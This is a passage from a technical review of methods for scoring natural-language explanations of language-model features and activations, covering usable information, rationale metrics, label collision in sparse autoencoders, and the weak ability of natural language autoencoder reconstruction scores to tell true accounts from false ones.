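Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest expected log penalty a predictor in *V* can achieve with *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest it can achieve without *X*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* is more limited, processing *X* can create usable information, as decryption does, but it never creates mutual information.

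The concept of usable information explains how a description of an activation can help a reader. A verbalizer computes its text from the activation, so the text can't contain information about the network that the activation lacks. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that an ideal reader who already has everything an explanation was computed from gains nothing from the explanation. People gain from explanations because they can't make sense of a list of several thousand numbers. Usable information also distinguishes "399" from "the product of 3, 7 and 19", although both carry the same number of bits of information.

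The definition refers to the best predictor in the set, so one reader's gain is only a lower bound on the usable information, and that bound can be loose. Guo and colleagues trained two models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. They gave Qwen3-14B, which stood in for a human auditor, an input and the most important SAE features, and asked it whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. For an ideal reader, three features contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen's accuracy improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five, well short of what was available. An explanation may therefore be informative even when a reader gains little from it, because the reader may need training or a clearer explanation.

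Features suit this kind of scoring well because researchers can measure exactly whether a feature fires. To score an explanation of a single activation, they must choose something else to predict, such as the model's next sentence or its answer to a slightly different prompt. That choice can determine the score. For example, knowing that the prompt contains the word "kettle" helps a reader guess the prompt but not the answer to a multiplication problem. If no observable outcome depends on a claim, such as the claim that a model finds a symmetry satisfying, no scoring rule can reward or penalize it. A gain of 0 shows only that the explanation didn't help this reader predict this outcome.

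### From rationales to activations

Researchers first developed scores of this kind for rationales, texts that justify a model's answer to a question. A rationale doesn't necessarily describe the network's internals, but it can be uninformative in the same way. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained one model, the reader, to predict another model's answers and tested whether rationales helped. Each example scores 1 if the reader predicts the answer correctly only with the rationale, −1 if it does so only without the rationale, and 0 otherwise.

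To account for rationales that simply state the answer, they also split the examples by whether the reader could get the answer from the rationale alone, averaged the scores in each group, and then averaged the two results. Rationales written by people scored 14.7 points on a set of commonsense questions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader was 93.7% accurate with one model's rationales, but those rationales scored −15.8, mainly because the ones that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the reader. Measuring only accuracy with the rationale would have missed this. Human quality ratings didn't track the score and were more closely related to whether the rationale gave away the answer.

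Hase and colleagues used right and wrong answers instead of probabilities because their reader's probabilities weren't calibrated. This makes the score coarse, since a rationale that raises the reader's confidence from 55% to 95% gets 0. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used log probabilities in *REV*. Their baseline is a vacuous rationale that combines the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one reader on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the real rationale. The score is the difference between the two readers' log probabilities for the answer.

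Chen and colleagues found that the vacuous rationales scored quite high on two accuracy-based metrics, including the one from Hase and colleagues, but low on REV. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters who were asked how much information each rationale added. Human-written rationales averaged 0.79 on one set of commonsense questions but only 0.08 on a dataset where most of them follow a template such as "A implies B". These results are good evidence that a log score can detect empty text, although only for rationales and only with readers trained for the task.

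REV doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. Rationales from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two older language models, had similar average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it matters less for interpretability, where the aim is to predict what a model does even when it is wrong.

Later work on models' explanations of their own answers also measures how much the explanations improve predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations helped predict the behavior of every model it tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found a benefit, but its size depended on the reader and on how the researchers constructed the test questions. Explanations made human readers more confident as well as more accurate, and a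 proper scoring rule would show whether the extra confidence was justified.

Ning and colleagues used a proper scoring rule, though for explanations of planned experiments rather than network internals. Their reader forecast a range for each result, and the score penalized wide ranges and results that fell outside them. In experiments on predicting chemical toxicity, explanations reduced the average difference between two forecasts of the same result by 64.5%. But the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204, and the range score didn't improve. Explanations borrowed from nearly identical experiments had much the same effect. In a separate test, the reader's error fell when the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, so the reader could use a good explanation. Agreement between forecasts, or between readers, is therefore not evidence that an explanation is informative.

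Few researchers, if any, seem to have judged explanations of features or activations by a log or Brier score. Surprisal scoring comes close, because it starts with the log probability that an explanation adds to a text, but Paulo and colleagues then reduce the results to a ranking. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer, because its reader, Claude Opus 4.8, states the probability that a claim about a model's behavior is true, and can consult an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder first. But the study scores these probabilities by accuracy and AUC, neither of which measures calibration.

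The missing scores would take little work to calculate. The probabilities in that study could be used directly to calculate a log score, and Paulo and colleagues note that detection and fuzzing could use the probabilities the reader assigns to its "yes" and "no" answers. The main extra work would be recalibrating the reader and correcting for the sample's artificial base rate.

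## Telling one feature from similar features

An explanation can help a reader make good predictions about a feature without identifying which feature it describes. If a hundred features have the label "plural nouns", a reader who knows only the label can't tell them apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where one label is true of many features. This is the reverse of the problem where one neuron fires on many unrelated things. Collision matters most when researchers use a label as a name. For example, the claim "The model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" could be about any of the hundred.

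### One label on 101 features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how features combine to produce a model's behavior, and labeled the features involved by hand. McCann reanalyzed the labels from that project for 722 features in two small language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate that the paper mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

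The 722 features have only 235 different labels. Of these labels, 129 each belong to a single feature, and the other 106 cover the remaining 593 features, so 82.1% of features share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features. McCann describes these features as spanning 18 layers, but the paper's table counts each combination of a layer and a component, such as the attention output, as a separate site. The average label covers 3.07 features, but this understates the problem because most features are in the larger groups. By McCann's counts, the label of a randomly chosen feature covers more than 20 features on average.

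These figures aren't estimates for a whole SAE, because Marks and colleagues were looking for features that affect two tasks. In one, the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and in the other, a classifier guesses a person's profession from a biography. As one would expect from these tasks, 13 of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number, and the other two are "he" and "she". A random sample of features would probably have more varied labels. But researchers who study one behavior usually look at a set of related features like this one, and they have the greatest need to tell the features apart.

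The labelers knew that some of these features differed. Their notes describe features labeled "plural nouns" as firing in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. A longer label could have included these details, so at least some of the collisions come from short labels.

### How many bits a label carries

McCann measures collision by the mutual information between a feature and its label. Suppose someone picks one of *N* features at random and shows the reader only its label. Before seeing the label, the reader's uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. If *n* features have that label, the reader still has *n* equally likely candidates, or log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is the average reduction:

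*I*(*F*; *A*) = log₂ *N* − Σₐ (*n*ₐ/*N*) log₂ *n*ₐ

Here *F* is the feature, *A* is its label, and *n*ₐ is the number of features with label *a*. For these labels, the sum is 2.85 bits, so the mutual information is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

A label that only one feature has supplies all 9.50 bits. "Plural nouns" applies to 101 of the 722 features, so it leaves log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits of uncertainty and supplies only 2.84. Since 14% of the features have this label, it contributes 0.14 × 6.66 = 0.93 bits to the average remaining uncertainty, a third of the total. The 70% figure therefore depends heavily on how many plural-noun features are in the collection.

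Short labels collide mainly because people keep choosing the same ones, though McCann argues that collision is built into short labels. Identifying one of 34 million features takes 25 bits. A set of 235 labels can carry at most log₂ 235 = 7.9 bits, but three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion combinations, or 40 bits. Short labels could therefore tell the features apart even if only a small fraction of these combinations make sense.

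The calculation also treats any difference in wording as a different label. It counts "promotes plural verbs", "promotes plural verb forms" and "predicts plural verbs", which together cover 41 features, as three labels, although they seem to mean much the same thing. The calculation therefore probably underestimates the amount of collision.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that have different coffee-related labels, all machine-written, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five labels. The test was small, with only fifty words or phrases, but the differences in wording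 seem to have been a poor guide to the differences between the features.

Comparing the meanings of labels can catch such near-repeats. *SAEExplainer* does this for 2,000 features from another layer of the same model. The test takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measures what share of them are also among the 10% of pairs with the most similar explanations. If explanations were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, so features with dissimilar directions got similar labels more often than chance. The share was 6.7% for Claude's labels and 3.7% for labels from an explainer trained on the features' activations.

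McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones. These results show that the choice of explainer matters, but they don't include human labels. The test could also give a good score to an explainer whose texts were all vague, if the most similar 10% is picked from each explainer's own explanations, as the definition implies.

### Why detection scores miss collisions

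McCann proves that two features with the same explanation must get the same detection score if they fire on exactly the same test texts. This holds for any score that depends only on the explanation and on which texts activate the feature. A score of 95% for "plural nouns" therefore can't show which of the two features the label identifies.

The proof is sound but rests on a strong assumption, as McCann acknowledges. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, no other test based only on which texts activate them could separate them either. McCann argues that features with the same label should at least fire on similar texts. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether they do.

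If the features fire on different texts, their shared label can't be an exact rule for both. For example, "plural nouns" is too general for a feature that fires only on plural nouns in algebra. Many collisions are therefore the familiar problem of an overly general label. Detection can reveal this error for "plural nouns" if the texts where the feature doesn't fire include enough plural nouns, as random texts usually would. It usually misses the same error in labels for rarer topics, such as "words to do with medicine".

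Detection also doesn't test where in a text a feature fires. One feature might fire on plural subjects and another on the verbs that follow them. If both fire somewhere in every test text that contains a plural subject, detection can't distinguish them. Fuzzing could, because it tests particular tokens.

### Discrimination scoring

McCann's main proposal is to test an explanation on texts that separate its feature from similar ones. Ma and colleagues chose silent texts that resembled the firing texts, whereas this method chooses texts on which particular rival features fire. Discrimination scoring works as follows:

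1. The researcher records which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature *f*, the researcher finds the *k* features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. Similarity is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
3. For each of these neighbors *g*, the researcher draws *m* pairs of texts. In each pair, *t*⁺ activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*⁻ activates *g* but not *f*.
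4. The reader sees the explanation *E* of *f* and estimates the probability *J* that the feature fires on each text.
5. The score is the share of pairs in which *t*⁺ gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbors.

As a formula, with the sum running over the *k* neighbors, the score is

*S*(*f*) = (1/*k*) Σ Pr[*J*(*t*⁺, *E*) > *J*(*t*⁻, *E*)]

Suppose the invented drug feature's two nearest neighbors are a feature that fires on symptoms and one that fires on hospitals. The table shows two pairs for each neighbor, with the reader's probability for *t*⁺ followed by the one for *t*⁻.

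| Drug feature fires (*t*⁺) | Only the neighbor fires (*t*⁻) | "names of drugs in dosing instructions" | "words to do with medicine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day" | "She woke with a fever and a sore throat" | 98%, 3% | 95%, 95% |
| "Swallow one aspirin with food" | "The rash had spread to both arms" | 90%, 2% | 85%, 90% |
| "Give 5 ml of paracetamol at night" | "The clinic opens at nine" | 97%, 2% | 95%, 90% |
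| "Inject 10 units of insulin before meals" | "The surgeon left the ward at noon" | 96%, 4% | 95%, 95% |

The precise explanation puts all four pairs in the right order and scores 1, although the vague one scored higher in the detection test. The vague explanation gets one pair right, one wrong and two tied. McCann's formula counts ties as failures, so the vague explanation scores 0.25. Counting each tie as half would give it 0.5, the score for guessing. McCann says an explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, but this is correct only if ties count as half. A reader who answers just "yes" or "no" will produce many ties, so how they are counted can change the score a lot.

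McCann suggests eight neighbors and four pairs for each, which makes 32 pairs and 64 judgments. He estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score, apparently treating a detection score as a single comparison. The detection test that Paulo and colleagues use has 200 texts, so discrimination scoring would need fewer judgments. Finding the neighbors may take more computation than the scoring, because an SAE with a million features has 500 billion pairs of features to compare. With only 32 pairs, an explanation whose true score is 0.5 could easily score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

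If a neighbor fires only where *f* also fires, there is no *t*⁻ to draw. Zhang and Wang examined pairs of features with similar directions, and in 15.3% of them, one feature's firing positions were largely contained in the other's. When two features fire in nearly the same places, the few texts that separate them may be borderline cases in which one feature barely fires. A researcher would need to drop neighbors without suitable texts and report how many there were.

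An explanation can get a good discrimination score and still be wrong. "Numbers and units" would rank most of the dosing instructions above the other texts, although it doesn't mention drugs. McCann therefore proposes using discrimination scoring alongside detection. But McCann doesn't run the score with a judge, so we don't know how it behaves on real explanations. The paper also only conjectures that explanations would rank in much the same order if researchers chose the neighbors differently.

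### Dividing by the number of features that share a label

McCann also proposes collision-adjusted detection, a correction that requires no new judgments. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features with the same label. With 101 features labeled "plural nouns", a detection score of 0.95 for that label would become 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009.

The correction can rank a useless label above a good one. Suppose two features in different layers both fire on plural nouns, and both are labeled "plural nouns" with a detection score of 0.95. Their adjusted scores are 0.475. A meaningless label that no other feature has would score about 0.5 on detection by chance and keep that score. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one of the features. Labeling another layer could lower the adjusted scores even though the original labels were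 just as good.

Reporting the number of features that share a label next to the detection score would provide the same information without these distortions.

### When a shared label is right

The strongest defense of shared labels is that a model may represent the same thing in several places. Each layer adds to the running activation without replacing it, so a feature can persist from one layer to the next. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that most features of the running activation change relatively little across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features between two neighboring layers and compared their automatic explanations. The similarity of the explanations averaged 0.68 where the features' directions matched very closely and 0.16 where they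 matched poorly. Most of the close matches were features for single names, such as "Cruz", and giving both of those features the same label would be correct. The result may not extend to more abstract features.

Persistence can't explain most of the collisions on "plural nouns". If each of the 18 sites had one such feature, there would be only 18, not 101. A reader who knew the site as well as the label would still have at least log₂(101/18) = 2.5 bits of uncertainty on average. The ten features labeled "she" are all at a single site, and the nine labeled "he" are also all at a single site.

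Features with the same label may also do different things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found that removing certain plural features from a subject made Pythia 70M write a singular verb. Some other features also marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. Two features could both deserve the label "plural nouns" even though only one influences the verb. If they fire on the same texts, discrimination scoring wouldn't reveal this difference, but changing each feature's value and observing the output would.

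Other repeats come from duplicate features, which arise when the SAE learns nearly the same feature more than once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers can find duplicates by comparing the features' directions, and that duplicates tend to fire together. No description of when they fire could tell perfect duplicates apart, so it makes no sense to penalize an explainer for giving them the same label.

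However, two features with similar directions aren't necessarily duplicates. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of the pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions. In one pair, the first feature fired 316 times, on "the", and the second fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the activation made the same next word more likely. These two features could reasonably share a label for their effect on the output, but their labels for when they fire should differ.

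### Swapping explanations between similar features

Researchers can also test specificity with a shuffled control, in which the reader repeats the test on the same examples with an explanation written for a different feature. If the wrong explanation does almost as well as the right one, the right one isn't specific to its feature. The control is easy to pass when the swapped explanations come from unrelated features, as when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons.

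Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied SAE features in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, as it carried out simulated household tasks. A vision-language model described what the robot was doing when a feature's value rose. A judge then used only the description to predict the feature's activation on new video clips. They also used a harder, shuffled control, in which the judge scored the same clips using another feature's description.

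Across 12 feature-task pairs, the real descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.76 and the shuffled ones 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. The real description did better in 11 of the 12 cases, but in four of those by only 0.06 or less. The description "Placing the grasped book into the back compartment of the caddy and releasing it" scored 0.97, while the shuffled description scored 0.92 on the same clips. The 0.97 alone would have made the real description look like one of the best in the study. It was accurate but hardly specific, because other features on that task had similar descriptions.

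A large gap can also mislead. Another feature's description scored only 0.53, barely better than guessing, but it beat the shuffled description by 0.46 because the shuffled one scored 0.07. A shuffled description can score far below chance if it mainly fits clips on which the feature is inactive. Researchers therefore need to report the score as well as the gap.

The study is also small, with only about 20 clips per combination, so an individual AUC could be off by about 0.2. The average gap of 0.17 has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24 if only the choice of clips varies, but −0.01 to 0.35 if the choice of features and tasks also varies. The descriptions were more specific than shuffled ones for most of these features, but the evidence that this would hold for other features is weak.

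## Telling an activation, and a true account of it, from close rivals

Researchers can also test an explanation of a single activation by comparison. In an identification test, the explanation has to fit its own activation better than it fits others. In a discrimination test, a true account of an activation has to score higher than a false one. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï ran both tests on the same NLA. Its explanations identified their activations perfectly, but true accounts scored higher than false ones only slightly more often than chance.

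### Finding the activation with a wrong description

In the earlier example, the model has just written "399" as the product of 19 and 21 and is about to check the last digits. Suppose there are 1,000 activations, each from a different transcript, and only this transcript involves 19 and 21.

| Explanation | Activations it fits or nearly fits, of 1,000 (invented) | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has an answer and will check it." | 200 | Yes |
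| "The model has multiplied 19 by 21 and will check the last digits." | 1 | Yes |
| "The model has multiplied 19 by 21 and will check by long division." | 1 | No |

The explanation about long division is wrong about what the model will do next, but a reader could use it to find the activation as easily as they could with the correct explanation, because the two numbers are enough to identify it. Once an explanation contains a distinctive detail, getting the rest right adds little or nothing to its score on an identification test.

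An account can also be true of an activation it wasn't written for. For example, "The model is multiplying two numbers" might be written for an activation from one transcript and still be true of an activation from another. Denamganaï therefore says identification measures where an account came from, and warns against reporting it as a measure of truth.

Discrimination is closer to what an auditor needs, which is to decide whether to believe a claim or its negation. Comparing the two avoids having to choose a cutoff for "true enough". In practice, researchers replace the claim with a specific alternative, such as "long division" for "the last digits". The claim and the alternative could both be false, so comparing them only makes sense if one is known to be true.

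### What the reconstruction score rewards

To measure how well the verbalizer's partner model, the reconstructor, rebuilds activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average of all the activations, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations were 0.5 to *h̄* and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after their initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

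The verbalizer can't get this score above 0 by writing the same text every time, so its text has to help the reconstructor tell activations apart. But the formula compares each reconstruction with only one activation, and never compares two accounts of that activation. A false claim lowers the score only if it moves the reconstruction further from the activation.

Some true and informative claims can't raise the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* gives an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, so it carries 1 bit of information. The remaining two cancel out because they point in opposite directions, so the reconstructor's best guess is on average no closer than it was without the explanation.

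Unsurprisingly, then, NLAs do well at identification. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had a model describe activations and then tried to use each description to find its activation in a pool of 1,000. Denamganaï recounts that this worked 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations also beat the descriptions at sorting texts into categories.

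An explanation can distinguish an activation from others without describing it accurately. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports results for NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A language model that read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time. But a judge that compared the explanations with the source text found 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, so a correct claim about the model's plans could count against an explanation. Even so, many of the details were probably invented.

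### Lineups and the pairwise success rate

Denamganaï tested discrimination with lineups. Each lineup belongs to one activation and contains one account assumed to be true and up to eight rivals. The reconstructor turns every account into a vector, and the account's score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The pairwise success rate is the share of rivals that the true account outscores, averaged over conversations:

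*S* = average over conversations of (1/*K*) Σ 1[*s*(true account) > *s*(rival *k*)]

*K* is the number of rivals, *s* is an account's score, and 1[ ] is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the true account scores 0.930 and the eight rivals score 0.934, 0.931, 0.929, 0.928, 0.927, 0.925, 0.921 and 0.915. The true account beats six of the eight, so its success rate is 75%. Guessing gives 50% however many rivals there are. But the chance of guessing which account in the whole lineup is the true one falls as rivals are added, and is 1 in 9 with eight rivals.

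A high success rate doesn't guarantee that an auditor could separate true accounts from false ones with a single cutoff score for all conversations. Suppose the true and false accounts score 0.95 and 0.94 in one conversation, and 0.91 and 0.90 in another. The true account scores higher both times, so the success rate is 100%, but any cutoff low enough to accept both true accounts would also accept the false one that scored 0.94.

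The reconstructor stands in for a human reader, since Denamganaï couldn't have people make this many comparisons. It has two advantages over a person, because it trained with the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation, which a person never sees. The lineup tests whether the reconstruction score could warn a reader that a claim was wrong. It doesn't test whether a person would understand the explanation, because the explanation itself is the account assumed to be true, and anyone who believed it would choose correctly every time.

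### 320 wins out of 320, then 60.2%

The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 40 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. From each conversation, Denamganaï took one activation at layer 21, two tokens before the end, and had the verbalizer explain it.

For the identification test, the rivals were eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons.

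Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the rivals for the discrimination test by changing one, two or four claims in each explanation while keeping the grammar, style and length the same. Between 96% and 98% of the words in each rival were still the verbalizer's. A rival counted as false if the new content didn't appear anywhere in the conversation. Typical changes replaced "hypertension" with "hypercholesterolemia" and a command for fetching data from a website with one for sending data.

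Some rewrites only swapped in a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", which leaves the claim true. Denamganaï used a language model to check for this and kept only the rivals it classified as changed in meaning. These were 48% of the one-claim rivals, 71% of the two-claim rivals and 75% of the four-claim rivals. The model had proved reliable on identical pairs and heavily altered ones, which are easy cases. Its accuracy on single-word changes is less certain.

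Against the one-claim rivals, the true account won 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. Changing more claims made little difference, and the rate ranged from 56% to 64% across the three kinds of rival. This may be because the rewriter rarely changed more than one or two words, even when it was supposed to change four claims.

Denamganaï also used the accounts that had been altered to be false to search for the right activation among all 40, and found it 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% using the originals. This is the clearest evidence that identification doesn't imply discrimination.

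It is less clear how poorly the NLA discriminates. The 95% interval for the one-claim result runs from 47% to 73%, which is consistent with both guessing and a moderately useful signal. Denamganaï predicted that the interval would include 50%, but a small sample makes that prediction easy to satisfy. There is some sign of a real effect. When a program swapped one word without deliberately making a claim false, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time across six swapping methods. Fluent false accounts were easier to reject than these mechanical swaps, the opposite of what Denamganaï had expected, although the intervals overlap.

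A more serious problem is the assumption that the verbalizer's own explanation is true. The judge in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* rated 92.6% of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as unsupported or contradicted. If the verbalizer wrote "trademark" when the conversation was about patents, changing the word to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either. If only a quarter of the claims were true before editing, the reconstructor could be right on 91% of those and at chance on the rest, and its overall rate would still be 0.25 × 91% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%. Checking the claims against the conversations before editing them would show how much this matters.

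### Changing "trademark" to "copyright"

One of the explanations contains nine claims, including that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Its rival changes only "trademark" to "copyright", which makes one of the nine claims false. A light paraphrase of the same explanation changes four words and keeps all nine claims true. The table shows how much each kind of edit increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, averaged over conversations.

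| Account given to the reconstructor | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Original with one claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different activation | 23.86° |

The true paraphrase therefore did about 30 times as much damage as the false edit. A researcher who used reconstruction error to choose between these versions would usually pick the false one, because it stays closer to the verbalizer's wording.

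The false edit has so little effect on the score because it moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error, and the score measures only the reconstruction's distance from the activation. The original reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22°, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6°. By Pythagoras, which is a good approximation for angles this small, the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°.

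The result might instead arise because the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, which could make the reconstructor work poorly on anything another model wrote. To check this, Denamganaï had the outside model reword explanations from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to the explanation of a different activation, while shuffling the original words moved it 15.2%. The reconstructor can evidently use ordinary English from another author, although about 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way.

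The cosine score may also discard information in the reconstructor's output. A small classifier trained on that output distinguished original explanations from rewordings 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. But the rewordings were also true, so the classifier may only have learned to recognize the verbalizer's style. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the false rivals.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar pattern with a different test of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is the score for a mismatched activation and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the explanations one at a time, the score fell by more than 0.05 for about 2% of them. Paraphrasing the explanations left the reconstruction largely intact, but hiding their content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends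 mostly on the general subject.

The 2% is a lower bound. In a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the true share could be several times higher. Some of the claims may also have been false to begin with, in which case a good reconstructor should ignore them. Even with these caveats, the score is a poor check on details, because it stayed high even though most of the specific claims contributed little to it.

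### How the choice of rivals sets the difficulty

An explanation needs only enough detail to rule out the rivals in the test. For the activation at "399", the requirements might be:

| Rivals | What the explanation must mention |
|---|---|
| Activations from random web text | Arithmetic |
| Activations from other multiplication problems | The numbers 19 and 21 |
| Activations from other tokens in the same transcript | That the model has just written "399" |
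| A false account in which the model checks by long division | How the model will check its answer |

Denamganaï's identification test was relatively easy because all the rivals came from other conversations. A rough summary of the subject would probably have won most of the 320 comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the explanations can distinguish one moment in a conversation from the next.

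*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* uses harder rivals, drawn from 658 pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model is given only an explanation and answers a question such as "Who lent the book?" The score is ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer with the right explanation, and q is the probability that it gives the same answer with the other text's explanation. If p is 80% and q is 20%, the score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. If both explanations mention only that someone lent a book, p and q are both 50% and the score is 0.

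When the researchers trained their own NLAs, this score started at roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats and reached 1.2 to 2.4 within a few hundred training steps, so the explanations contained some details that distinguished a text from its near twin. This doesn't contradict Denamganaï's result, because an explanation can be informative even when the reconstruction score is a poor check on it. For example, a reader can get the right answer from the words "Alice lent Bob a book" even if swapping the names would hardly change the reconstruction score.

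Rivals can also be too close. If two accounts differ only by a synonym, both are true and 50% is the correct result. 50% is also correct if the activation doesn't contain the detail that separates them. Dingeto found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject, so the activation may lack the relevant detail for many claims about names and numbers. A low success rate is stronger evidence against an NLA when another method can recover the disputed detail from the same activation.

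All of Denamganaï's rival accounts said something false about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could in principle have rejected them. The experiment doesn't test claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter most for oversight. Such claims might be harder to check than details of the text, or easier if the activation represents them more strongly. One of Denamganaï's suggestions is to change the model's internal state directly while keeping the transcript the same. Researchers would then know the right answer, while someone with only the transcript would have to guess.

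The experiment also covers only one released NLA. Bazzani and Mossing have since developed versions that make fewer false claims, and those could give different results.

### Does accurate reconstruction explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the criterion and would remain even for a better NLA. Their argument has six steps:

1. An explanation can contain identifying clauses, which pick out an internal state, and characterizing clauses, which describe what that state does.
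2. An explanation is faithful only if the state really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
3. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the reconstructed vector is to the activation.
4. Two explanations that lead to equally close vectors therefore get the same score, even if only one of them is faithful.
5. Identifying clauses can be enough to produce a close vector, and a characterizing clause earns credit only for moving the vector closer.
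6. An accurate reconstruction therefore shows that an explanation identifies the activation, but not that it is faithful.

Their example is an explanation that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

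They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers thought the model first identified the state as Texas, so they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This experiment tested a prediction of their explanation, which a reconstruction test does not do. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

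Steps 3 and 4 follow directly from the formula, and the conclusion is correct. But Šekrst and Geld overstate it when they describe the score as completely insensitive to characterizing clauses. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model, so "softening bad news" and "estimating social class" will probably produce different vectors, and the true description may tend to produce the one closer to the original activation. The score would then be weak evidence of faithfulness. Denamganaï's and Dingeto's experiments don't settle this, because neither measured whether characterizing clauses were true.

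Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether an explanation's claims are true, at least for claims about the text. When they deleted claims from explanations one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one. The pattern was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if closeness to the subject mattered and truth didn't. Both could matter, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

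### How the developers check their explanations

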